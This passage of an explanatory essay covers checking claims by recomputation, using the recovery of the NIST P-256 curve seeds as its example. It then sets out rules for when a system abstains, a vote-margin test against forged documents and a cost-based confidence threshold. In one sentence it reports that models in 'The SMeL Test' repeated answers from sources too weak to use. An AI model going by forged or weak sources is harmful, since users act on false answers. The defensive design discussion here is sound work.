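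The story was wrong. Anthropic's researchers and Claude found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started with the time on a computer's clock. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes writing his own program to verify this. If the generator starts from the timestamp for 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd candidate is the published seed for P-256, a widely used curve.

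The match is almost certainly not a coincidence. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so trying 10,000 candidates for each second gives about 630 billion numbers. A seed has 160 bits, so the chance that any of those numbers would match a given random seed is less than one in a trillion trillion trillion. Anyone can repeat the calculation, so accepting the match doesn't require trusting Anthropic, Valsorda or the NSA.

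The match shows how to produce the seeds, but not why the NSA used those particular ones. The procedure gives about twice as many valid seeds as the agency published, and Valsorda found no good explanation for the missing ones. He calculated that even if the NSA could have picked any second in 1997–98 and any of the first 16 candidates, it would have had only about a billion options, or 30 bits of choice. That rules out a known technique for choosing a weak curve, which relied on 70 bits of choice.

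Probably only a small share of everyday claims can be checked like this, though nobody appears to have measured it. People often ask about events, decisions and other people's experiences, which no calculation can reproduce. The SEC's approval of a fund, a supplier's bank details and an eyewitness account of a flood all depend on somebody's word or records. Recomputing the total in a company's accounts can show whether the addition is right, but not whether the sales took place.

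### When to give no answer

A system needs a rule for when to abstain on claims that nobody can recompute. It cannot identify the forged votes, but it can measure how far ahead the leading answer is. If that lead is larger than *m*, the answer would still be ahead without its forged votes.

Suppose a system's designers want to tolerate two forgeries among ten documents. With seven correct votes, one honest wrong vote and two forged ones, the result is 7 to 3, so the system answers. With six forgeries, the wrong answer leads by 6 to 4, but a lead of two is too small, so the system abstains. With eight forgeries, the wrong answer leads by 8 to 2, and the system gives it. Designers cannot tell from the votes whether the limit of two was realistic, so they have to base it on other evidence, such as who can write the documents. Software, rather than the model, should apply the rule, because the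 models in *The SMeL Test* often repeated an answer from a source that was too weak to use.

The required confidence depends on the cost of a mistake. If a correct answer is worth *G* and a wrong one costs *L*, answering is better than abstaining when the probability of being correct is above

L / (G + L)

The confidence threshold for acting on an answer is 90% if a mistake does nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good, and 99% if it does 99 times as much. Three messages confirming a supplier's new account number might justify 99.9% confidence if they are independent, but only 90% if they share an origin. If the threshold is 99%, an agent that cannot tell whether the messages are independent should ask the user before it pays.
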